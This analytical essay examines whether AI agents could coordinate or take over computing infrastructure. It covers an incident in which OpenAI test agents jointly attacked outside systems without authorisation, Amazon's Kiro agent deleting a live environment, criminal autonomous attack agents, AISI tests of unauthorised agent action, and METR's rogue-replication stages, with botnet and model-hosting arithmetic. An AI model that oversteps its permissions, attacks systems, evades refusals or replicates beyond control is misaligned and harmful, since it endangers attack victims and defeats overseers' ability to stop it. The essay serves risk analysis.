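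The group could correct other mistakes. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of system restarts and nothing happened, others soon rejected its theory. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test, because an agent had only one chance to submit and could not stay to see the result. Additional agents therefore contributed labour and ideas, but no independent check on the group's most important assumption.

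### One model, one aim, one company's computers

About 95 per cent of the participants ran the same internal OpenAI research model, which was trained for abilities including persistence and collaboration with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. Agents often understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the background shared by similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers might need longer explanations and have more reason to distrust them.

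But similarity alone does not produce this behaviour, since the teams of identical agents in the simulated world did badly. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which suggests that the agents need not be identical, but its 5 per cent share is too small to show that a thoroughly mixed group would work as well.

The common aim probably mattered at least as much. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a general way to pass, and one agent's success didn't reduce the others' chances. Some had exactly the same task, so they formed teams. If only the first hundred agents could have passed, the agents would have had a reason to hide discoveries and mislead their rivals. Agents working for different customers would often have the same incentive.

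The participants were also a selected group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of the agents OpenAI started took part on the board. The rest may have solved their tasks, run out of budget or never found the channel. OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes agents that had already stayed on the board for hours, and is weak evidence of what an average agent would do.

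After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products reduced the rate of these break-ins more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for those products, but the experiments did not test what happens when somebody deliberately instructs a group of agents to attack.

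The agents depended on OpenAI's computers. The company started them at about the same time, paid for their long runs and connected them all to the service where they met. They used other people's machines during the attack, but their reasoning still ran on OpenAI's hardware. They also exchanged some files through outside services, though Wijk and colleagues think only a small minority of their communication took place outside the shared service. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the tests and disable the parts of the service that held the boards. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the main model's family, although it found one more version still running on 29 July.

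## How far is a commercial cloud under one control?

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. Cloud companies have similar control over far more machines, mostly through control planes. How much a single command can do depends on how the control plane works and how carefully the company has divided it.

### One request through a control plane

Suppose a railway company wants three copies of its booking program running at all times. It uses Kubernetes, an open-source control system that Google released in 2014 and the large clouds now offer. The request goes roughly like this:

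1. An engineer sends a short file that describes the result: three copies, each with 4 GB of memory. It doesn't name any machines.
2. A central program checks who the engineer is, whether that person may start programs here, and whether the request fits the company's quota.
3. The program stores the request in a database, as part of the "desired state".
4. A controller compares the desired state with the actual one. It finds no copies where there should be three, and adds three to the list of programs that need a machine.
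5. A scheduler discards the machines that lack room, scores the rest and picks the best. It may favour machines that are far apart, so one power cut won't stop all three copies.
6. Software on each chosen machine starts the copy and keeps reporting on its condition.

The controller keeps repeating the comparison in step 4. If a machine breaks at night, the controller counts two copies instead of three and requests another copy.

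Google's engineers built Kubernetes after years of running Borg, the company's internal system. In a 2015 paper, they reported that one Borg master program typically controlled a "cell" of about 10,000 machines. The master runs as five copies that decide by majority, like the five sites in the earlier example. The master can evict a low-priority program to make room for a more important one. If the master fails, programs that are already running continue.

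This is automatic coordination on a large scale. The machines work from one record, and the system assigns each program to one place and replaces what breaks. But it can correct only what engineers have set it to measure, so the controller will keep three copies of the railway's program running even if the program starts selling tickets for trains that don't exist.

Such a loop can even make a fault worse. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a fault on 29 September 2026 in a service that supports OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in a Swedish region. Traffic rose to about 20 times its normal level, and copies of the service could no longer open connections to their database. An automatic health check classed the copies as broken and restarted them, which left fewer to carry the load, so more failed the check. The fault lasted nearly six hours, until engineers changed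 the check. The database had been healthy throughout, but the loop had no way to detect an error in the check itself.

### How far one fault can spread

Cloud companies try to keep one mistake from affecting the whole cloud. They give regions their own control planes and release new software in stages, so that a bad version should fail in one place first. Physical faults often stay local. When part of a Virginia data centre overheated in May 2026, the damage stayed within one of the region's six availability zones, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. AWS moved traffic elsewhere, but the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still lost core functions for more than five hours.

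The following outages spread much further:

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Duration | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A policy record with blank fields | Every region | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, longer for some products | Existing rented machines and streams |
| AWS, 19 to 20 October 2025 | Two automatic programs interfered with each other | Northern Virginia, and some functions worldwide | 14 and a half hours | Machines that were already running |
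| Azure Front Door, 29 to 30 October 2025 | An incompatible configuration | Worldwide | Nearly 9 hours | Services that didn't depend on Front Door |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file | Worldwide | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | Websites on an older version of its software |
| Microsoft 365, 12 to 13 November 2026 | A hidden defect and heavy traffic | Worldwide | 23 hours 50 minutes | Teams chats and meetings, mostly |

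Google's staged release did not catch the fault because only the code went out in stages. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, explains that a program called Service Control checks whether requests are permitted and within quota. On 29 May Google began adding a new quota check, region by region. The faulty code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. On 12 June a policy of that kind entered the database with some fields blank. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

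Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on. As BTW Media points out, customers could continue existing work during the outage, but anything that needed a new decision from the control plane was at risk.

Google promised to send such data out gradually and to let requests through if a check breaks. Letting requests through makes sense for a quota check but would be dangerous for an identity check.

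Amazon's outage began with two copies of one repair program. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the company maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services use:

1. A planner regularly writes a new list of the machines that should answer at that address.
2. Three "enactors", in separate zones, put the lists into effect. Each checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in use.
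3. One enactor ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer lists, and a second enactor applied the latest.
4. The slow enactor then replaced the new list with its old one, because its check was by now out of date.
5. The second enactor was deleting old lists, and it deleted this one. The address now led nowhere, and the records were too inconsistent for any enactor to repair.

The slow enactor acted on outdated information, as the Frankfurt and Sydney sites did with their shared budget. Running three enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but also made it possible for them to conflict.

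People restored the address by hand in under three hours, but the failure had already disrupted another control loop. A manager program checks each physical server every few minutes and renews a "lease" on it. It needed DynamoDB to do this, so leases expired during the failure. When the database returned, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers had to limit new work and restart the machines running the manager program, and customers could not start new machines normally until the next afternoon.

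The failure also affected regions outside Virginia. Some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website for other regions, and customers of one data service couldn't run queries with an ordinary AWS identity in any region. So data centers in separate regions can still depend on one system that controls permissions.

Front Door, a worldwide network of machines, connects users to Microsoft's services and to other companies' websites. InfoQ (2025) reports that a faulty change to Front Door's configuration slowed or stopped Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' sites. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) states that Microsoft 365 was affected for 8 hours 20 minutes. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) confirms from outside measurements that machines across the global fleet failed to load properly. In its later account of the lessons, Microsoft set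 a target of about 10 minutes for automatically restoring the last working configuration.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a similar failure three weeks later. The company reported that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file its software uses to detect bots. Its systems sent the file to machines all over the world, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the program that handled the traffic.

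### Commands and chain reactions

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 spread differently. In July, a fix had introduced a defect into the company's gateway servers through the usual staged release. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months, so the staged release did not expose it. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had also tested mainly on less powerful machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

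About 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched to the gateways that also serve Exchange Online, Microsoft's email system. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was already out of service. Suppose that 100 servers normally run at 70 per cent of capacity. With 14 out of service, the other 86 have to run at 81 per cent. If 20 of those fail, the remaining 66 have to run at 106 per cent, and they start to fail too. Microsoft's software correctly moved traffic away from each failed server, but this increased the load on the servers that were still running.

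IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that over 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, and that barriers between groups of servers failed to contain the problem. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), based on the later incident report, gives the 80 per cent figure for North America only. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals, and cites an estimated 7 billion dollars in losses.

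Google's outage is much stronger evidence of common control than this one. At Google, one record changed what software did in every region within seconds. An overload that passes from server to server shows that the servers depend on one another, but nobody could use it to control what they do.

These cases also make containment failures look more common than they are. AWS promises a public report only when an outage has broad and significant effects, so faults contained within a zone or region seldom get one.

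After a large outage, engineers usually try to make the system less unified. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and divided gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Engineers can't divide everything, and new barriers cause problems too. When a temporary ban on updates to Azure's network gateways expired on 30 September 2026, many updates that should have gone out gradually resumed together. The surge overloaded control planes in 33 regions. Some gateways lost their connections because they couldn't fetch their settings. After about half an hour of failed attempts, they went back to the last good settings stored locally and started working again without central control.

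### Routing faults on the internet

One command can also affect every router in a company's private network. In January 2023 an engineer's command to one Microsoft router made it send messages to all the others, which then recalculated their routes. ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* reports that the routers couldn't forward packets correctly while recalculating. Most regions took about two hours to recover.

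A fault can spread across the internet even though nobody can command all of its networks. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing itself as the route to some of YouTube's addresses. Its provider passed the announcement on, other networks accepted it, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Nobody could order all those networks to drop the false route, so YouTube announced more specific routes to win traffic back. The fault ended when Pakistan Telecom's provider stopped passing on its announcements.

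Microsoft had a problem similar to YouTube's in April 2026. An outside network changed its configuration and cut off some access to Microsoft 365 for 27 minutes, according to a notice in Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026). Microsoft could not reverse the change, so it sent its traffic through other networks.

The difference is shrinking in practice. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that services such as Front Door take users' traffic at a nearby site and carry it over one private network instead of several independent ones. The internet still has no centre, but a few companies can now disrupt much of what people use it for.

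### The outages of November 2026

The day after the Microsoft 365 outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble with their systems. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News he was 98 per cent certain that no cyberattack was involved. He added that a technology expert, whom he didn't name, had suggested that "SI" might be responsible. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

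Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) and Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) quote the argument that programs able to write code and repair themselves would make one change after another, each affecting something else. These changes would overwhelm older systems that engineers had not designed for such speed. Mullin said that this "kind of makes sense", but he named no such program and gave no technical evidence. He also called the incidents unrelated, which makes them poor evidence of a single intelligence.

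The FAA's failure did involve an older network and a flood of messages, but the flood came from routers. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, presented at a hearing on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. The flood spread through the network and made radio and radar data unstable at 17 of the country's 22 centres for traffic between airports, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights.

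L3Harris, the FAA's contractor, puts more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reports that the FAA had not confirmed this explanation when the company announced it. The FAA and L3Harris divide the blame differently, but neither account involves AI. The FAA has an AI-supported tool for planning air traffic, but government officials and the tool's developer said it had played no part in the failure.

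Microsoft's explanation also includes no obvious role for AI, and the company explicitly ruled out AI agents as a cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. At United, pilots reported problems with a system that calculates an aircraft's final weight, and flights left late for about an hour and 40 minutes. The evidence on JPMorgan and United is thinner, since it comes mainly from brief statements in which the companies deny a cyberattack and don't discuss AI. Still, old software fails often enough that two faults could happen on the same day without a common cause.

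The expert was right that one change can have effects far away. Every outage in the table shows this, and ordinary programs and human mistakes were enough to cause those effects.

### AI agents with operating rights

An AI agent did play a part in a smaller fault at Amazon. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, the company's AI programming tool, make changes to a live AWS system. Kiro decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays this account from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

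Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says the fault affected only a service for tracking bills, in one of 39 regions. Both explanations can be true, because the agent's drastic decision could do no damage unless the agent had permission to carry it out. Amazon says the tool normally asks before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported that the tools had the same rights as the people using them and that no second person had to approve the changes. Amazon has since required a second person's approval for access to live systems.

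It is harder to establish how far providers had gone by late 2026. In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft announced agents that investigate faults in customers' systems. At launch, these mainly diagnosed problems and proposed repairs for a person to approve. Amazon's statement on Kiro gives no figure for how many of its own systems agents may change. In Microsoft's accounts of the two September 2026 faults, engineers spent hours looking for the cause and tried several remedies that failed. They may have had help from AI, but agents don't appear to have been running the cloud by themselves.

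A cloud would come much closer to being one intelligence if an agent could write the desired state. The agent could request a thousand copies of itself, and the ordinary controllers would find room for them, start them and replace any that failed, without the agent having to direct each machine. If an engineer stopped one copy by hand, a controller would start another, until somebody changed the desired state. If the agent could also set priorities, it could push customers' programs off their machines. The controllers would be no more intelligent than before, but they would be serving the aims of an intelligent agent.

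The agent's reach would depend on its credentials. If it could act on only one service in one region, a mistake or a hostile plan would affect only that service and whatever depended on it. Identity systems are the most dangerous to share because they can grant further rights. They also already connect otherwise separate services. Suped (2026) reports that Microsoft traced another long Microsoft 365 outage, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, to authentication settings that many services shared.

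Several agents would also need a shared memory, and a control plane has a better one than the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. Kubernetes prevents the kind of overwriting that happened on the board by rejecting a program's change to a record if another program has altered the record since the first program last read it. Agents using such a database would have an up-to-date record of what the others had done, and software would settle many of their conflicts.

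None of this would give the agents a common aim. Agents that repaired different services for different teams could share a database and still work against each other, as the two enactors did. Copies of one model with the same task would be more likely to act together, as they did in July.

The measures that contain ordinary faults would also slow such a group down. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove after failed health checks. Staged releases give people time to notice a bad change before it reaches the next region. These measures work against an agent only if it can't alter them, and requiring a second approval adds little protection if another copy of the same agent can give it.

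## Could a rogue system seize machines across the internet?

Limits on an agent's permissions offer little protection if the agent can break into other people's computers. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months by building a persistent botnet, a set of hijacked machines that obey a remote operator. Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, in which Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

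Amodei used "such a swarm" to mean one more capable than the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but with a similar disregard for what people had asked of it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage just before that phrase, in which he calls those agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and says a more capable group could have done catastrophic damage.

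Amodei was worried about what a swarm could do in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He did not predict that one would do it, as headlines that put the takeover itself 6 to 12 months away suggest. He was also arguing for a policy of slowing AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he believed that a slowdown of even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype.

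### What security specialists replied

The quickest objections came from network security professionals. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects several. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, and expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She would first ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how he got from the concept to reality.

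Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected on economic grounds that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch their activity and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, but someone has to pay for the chips. Either way, Lee said, defenders have a "leash" that they never had on a botnet.

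Other specialists thought a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. Both claims support Amodei's figure for damage more than his claim about the entire internet.

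Notch's complaint is fair. The warning includes no estimate of how many machines a swarm could infect or how quickly owners would clean them, and whether an infection spreads depends on both.

### When an infection grows and when it dies out

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. A simple equation, which researchers also use for diseases that people can catch more than once, describes its spread:

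dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

I is the number of infected machines, and N is the number with the flaw the worm uses, infected or not. The infection rate, β, is the number of machines that each infected one would infect per day if nearly all the others were uninfected. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have it, so the factor 1 − I/N slows the growth. The repair rate, γ, is the share of infected machines that their owners clean each day.

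At the start I/N is almost zero, so the number of infected machines changes by about (β − γ)I a day. The infection therefore grows only if

β > γ

and otherwise dies out. If it grows, it levels off when new infections and repairs balance, which happens at I = N(1 − γ/β).

Suppose that a million machines have a certain flaw and that each infected machine infects another every two days, so β is 0.5.

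| Share cleaned each day (γ) | Early growth | Infected machines in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Doubles every 1.7 days | 800,000 |
| 0.4 | Doubles every 6.9 days | 200,000 |
| 0.6 | Halves every 6.9 days | None |

In this model, a cleaned machine can catch the worm again because it still has the flaw. Patching does more good than cleaning because it removes the flaw. If owners patch half of the million machines and the worm picks its targets at random, both N and β fall by half. The infection then settles at 300,000 machines instead of 800,000 if γ is 0.1, and dies out if γ is 0.4.

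Among other simplifications, the model treats every machine as equally easy to reach, although firewalls and home routers hide many of them, and it keeps N fixed. An ordinary worm can use only the flaws its author knew about. Agents that found new flaws could add more vulnerable machines while owners were still patching the old flaws, which is a good reason to take a swarm of agents more seriously than a worm.

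Some attackers have automated part of this. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an attacker's server that Google's analysts found exposed on the internet. Software on the server had several models work out which flaw a new patch had fixed, then write an attack and launch it. The analysts said it was the first time they had seen attackers do this without a human in the loop. They also counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no patch, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. That count isn't limited to attacks that involved AI.

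Models also produce a lot of useless output. After the developers of PHP, a language many websites use, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online. Defenders can use models too. Engineers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have used leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its research platform. Greater AI ability could therefore raise β, γ or both, and nobody has measured either rate for a swarm on the open internet.

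### The Slammer worm of 2003

The Slammer worm, one of the fastest on record, began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. David Moore and colleagues, who measured the outbreak, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

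Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, so at its initial rate Slammer would have needed two minutes and 18 seconds. But its growth slowed because its own traffic filled the available links and fewer uninfected machines remained.

Slammer tried addresses at random. The internet's older addressing system has about 4.3 billion of them, so roughly one attempt in 57,000 would reach one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. If only 7,500 machines had been vulnerable, the number infected would have doubled about every 85 seconds.

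Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 machines infected by Slammer. A survey from the same month found about 172 million computers on the internet. Slammer therefore infected only about 0.04 per cent of the internet, even though it infected nearly every machine it could. Even a perfect worm can't infect a machine that lacks the flaw it exploits, which is the strongest point in favour of Dhamani's objection about varied systems.

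Traffic from those few machines slowed networks around the world, and the outbreak disrupted cash machines, airline check-in and an emergency call centre near Seattle. An attacker may therefore need only a tiny share of the internet's machines to "take over" in the sense of disrupting it for a while, but Slammer came nowhere near controlling most of them.

The worm didn't persist either. It stayed in working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, although an unpatched machine could soon catch it again. A persistent botnet would have to survive restarts and security updates, or reinfect machines faster than people cleaned them.

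### Software that everyone uses

The internet is less varied than Dhamani's objection suggests, because many people use the same few programs. Sabin, citing the New York Times, reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts, read private messages and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. WeChat has more than a billion users. A flaw in such an app gives a worm a much larger N than Slammer had, though the company that runs it may be able to block the worm for everyone at once.

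A software supplier can provide an even quicker route, because its customers' machines install updates automatically. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The crash was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the same update system could have reached those machines without spreading from one to the next.

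Agents have already tried to compromise software suppliers. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. In simulations by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did.

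These examples support Madduluri's point about damage, but the CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is also roughly 30 times the estimated 7 billion dollar cost of the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. A swarm might cause that much damage by hitting several suppliers at once, or by holding on to their systems for weeks. Neither would amount to taking over the entire internet, which has 77,900 separately run networks.

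### What a hijacked machine would have to do

Lee's objection about cost depends on how much of the thinking happens on the hijacked machines. There are three possibilities:

| On the hijacked machine | What the machine needs | What else has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Simple malware | Almost nothing | Usually a channel for the operator's commands |
| An agent that calls a model elsewhere | A small program and a connection | The distant model, and an account or server to pay for it |
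| The model itself | About 24 GB of graphics memory for a fairly capable small model, or 500 GB for Kimi K2.6 | Power and cooling, and links to other machines if they are to act together |

Simple malware can run on nearly any device. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes, about the length of a few sentences of text. Such a program can flood a website with traffic, send spam or hide where an attacker's connection comes from, but it only follows the rules its author wrote.

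An agent that calls a distant model also needs little from the hijacked machine. Even a home router could run the small program that sends the model a description of the situation, receives the next step and carries it out. Supplying the model is harder. By the earlier estimate, a rack of 72 chips can run about 3,600 agents with 25,000-token requests, so an agent on each of ten million devices would need about 2,800 racks, nearly half of Colossus 2.

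But most devices in a botnet don't need their own agent. One agent could direct a thousand devices running ordinary malware, and the botnet as a whole could still plan and adapt. Ten million devices would then need only 10,000 agents, which would take about three racks to run. This considerably weakens the objection about computing power.

An attacker can also steal access to a model, which is known as LLMjacking. Google's analysts have seen fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a day and total $1 million in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security. If a model costs $10 per million tokens written, $100,000 buys 10 billion tokens, enough for about 3,300 agents to write continuously for a day at 35 tokens a second. Charges for the tokens the model reads would reduce that number a good deal, but the July attack involved only about 700 agents.

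Thieves don't usually keep such access for long. In another case that Google described, a botnet used stolen credentials to make millions of calls to models in about 24 hours, until someone revoked them. If each agent made one call every ten seconds, three million calls would be enough to run about 350 agents for a day. A swarm that relied on stolen accounts would shift the cost to somebody else, but it would still be on Lee's leash. It would have to keep finding new accounts while providers looked for the sudden rise in use.

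Running the model on the hijacked machine removes the need for a provider, but it rules out most of the devices that botnets have used. Routers and cameras have far too little memory, and a large model spread across thousands of them would run far too slowly. The useful targets are computers with good graphics cards and servers that companies have already set up to run models.

Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that in early 2026 SentinelLabs and Censys, two internet security firms, found 175,000 servers in 130 countries that ran a popular program called Ollama and were open to anyone on the internet. About half could take actions as well as write text. If each could support just one agent, they would support nearly 150 times as many agents as used OpenAI's shared board in July. Most of them probably run small models, though, and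 their owners can close them to outsiders by setting a password.

### The largest botnets so far

Attackers have already assembled botnets with millions of machines:

| Botnet | Reported size | Mostly made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 devices | Cameras, video recorders and routers |
| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million devices | Cheap TV boxes and other Android devices |
| Conficker (2009) | 9 to 15 million computers | Windows PCs |
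| 911 S5 (shut down in 2024) | 19 million internet addresses | Home Windows PCs |
| Bredolab (2010) | 30 million computers | Windows PCs |

Such counts can be far too high. Researchers who controlled a botnet called Torpig for ten days in 2009 counted 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 machines, because a home computer's address changes from time to time. Even if the figure for Bredolab is right, that botnet was equivalent to only 0.6 per cent of the five billion phones and personal computers assumed earlier.

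Every botnet in the table was big enough for simple malware, and any of them could have hosted small programs that called a model elsewhere. BadBox 2.0 had millions of devices, but probably almost none could have run a capable model locally. If a botnet held ten million home computers and one in a hundred had a 24 GB graphics card, it could run about 100,000 agents, each with its own small model. Together they would be a serious opponent, although the cards would be slow at many tasks and would go offline whenever their owners switched off their computers.

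A botnet's size also reveals little about how the attacker got the machines. Many of the BadBox 2.0 devices carried malware when they left the factory, so nobody had to break into them one by one. An AI swarm could not easily copy that method within 6 to 12 months.

### Who was in charge?

Criminals gave the name Skynet, after the artificial intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, to a mode in which their AI attack agent would act without asking permission. Symantec, a security company, learned of the mode in the summer of 2026 from a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. The attackers mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, 2026).

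The model had instructions to look for new targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without approval. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports Symantec's observation that the agent's tools for finding more exposed models and stolen keys seemed meant to let it sustain itself, with each break-in able to provide resources for the next. In terms of the equation, this is an attempt to keep β above γ by stealing computing power as well as machines.

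It is unclear whether Skynet worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* also reports that the decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out. TechRadar says that the criminals stole data, but that Symantec didn't say how many break-ins succeeded. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that figure covers everyone who probed it. Skynet is good evidence of what some attackers want to build, but not that a self-sustaining swarm exists. In any case, people had written Skynet's aims.

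Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a system that certainly did harm. Researchers at the security company Acronis found a badly configured server with more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and stolen data. One person, whom they believe to be Taiwanese, had used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The system, called BOSSAI, took medical data from emergency services in Taipei and about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand it identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of the universities.

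Some BOSSAI agents wrote code, others scanned websites and others carried out attacks, but they did not interact with one another. The operator assigned tasks and followed progress through messaging apps, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). The agents could run several tools without the operator's approval, so they had some freedom over the details. But only the operator put all their results together, so by the four questions about unity, this was one person using unusually good tools.

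BOSSAI also gives Lee's argument some support. Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws, and Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator had to rent chips and run other open-weight models, which were less effective and made many mistakes. The refusals weakened the attacks in this case, but they are not a reliable barrier, since Skynet's instructions included a long passage intended to talk a model out of refusing.

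In other recent cases, AI did more of the work while people kept control of the aim:

| Case | Who chose the aim | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | The operators | Was meant to plan and run whole attacks; results unknown |
| BOSSAI | One person | Wrote code, scanned and attacked under that person's direction |
| JadePuffer | A person, who also chose the victim | Ran the attack after a person had supplied the first login |
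| Google's patch case | An unknown operator | Found flaws, then wrote and launched attacks |
| OpenAI's agents in July | No person asked for the attack | Chose the target and divided the work |

The agent JadePuffer locked a company's database and demanded a ransom. Sysdig, the firm that found it, says in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* that the agent once turned a failed login into a working one in 31 seconds. But it encrypted the data so that the victim could not have recovered it even by paying, and the payment address in the ransom note appears to have come from a textbook example.

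The July incident is the only case in the table in which no person wanted the attack, but there has been at least one other. AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own security tests. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a software supplier in that incident. These agents ran in tests that people had set up and could end. The criminals' tools were built to spread, and OpenAI's agents acted on aims that nobody had given them, but no known system has done both on a large scale.

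### Could a model spread by itself?

A system that did both would fit what METR, in 2024, called rogue replication. METR was considering AI agents that operate outside anyone's control and make more copies of themselves. In general terms, this would involve several stages:

1. A capable model gets beyond its developer's control. Someone might steal or publish the weights, or the model might copy them out itself.
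2. It obtains money or computing power, through honest work, fraud or theft.
3. It uses these to start more copies.
4. The copies keep running although people are trying to find them and shut them down.
5. Their number grows until they can do serious harm.

Such a model could rent computers instead of hijacking them if it earned enough money. The equation for worms still applies, but I is now the number of copies, N the number that the available computing power could support, β the rate at which each copy pays for new ones, and γ the rate at which people shut copies down. A model that earns less than it costs to run will disappear, even if it hides well.

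AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models' success rate in its simplified tests of self-replication skills rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI had found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI also judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, in part because they struggled to gain access to new computing power and to keep it. A growing population of copies would need those abilities most.

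A success rate of 60 per cent is also less alarming than it sounds, because a model that had to complete five such tasks in a row, with the same chance at each, would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. A thousand copies could make a thousand attempts, however, and an early success might be enough. But copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so their attempts would improve the odds less than a thousand independent attempts would.

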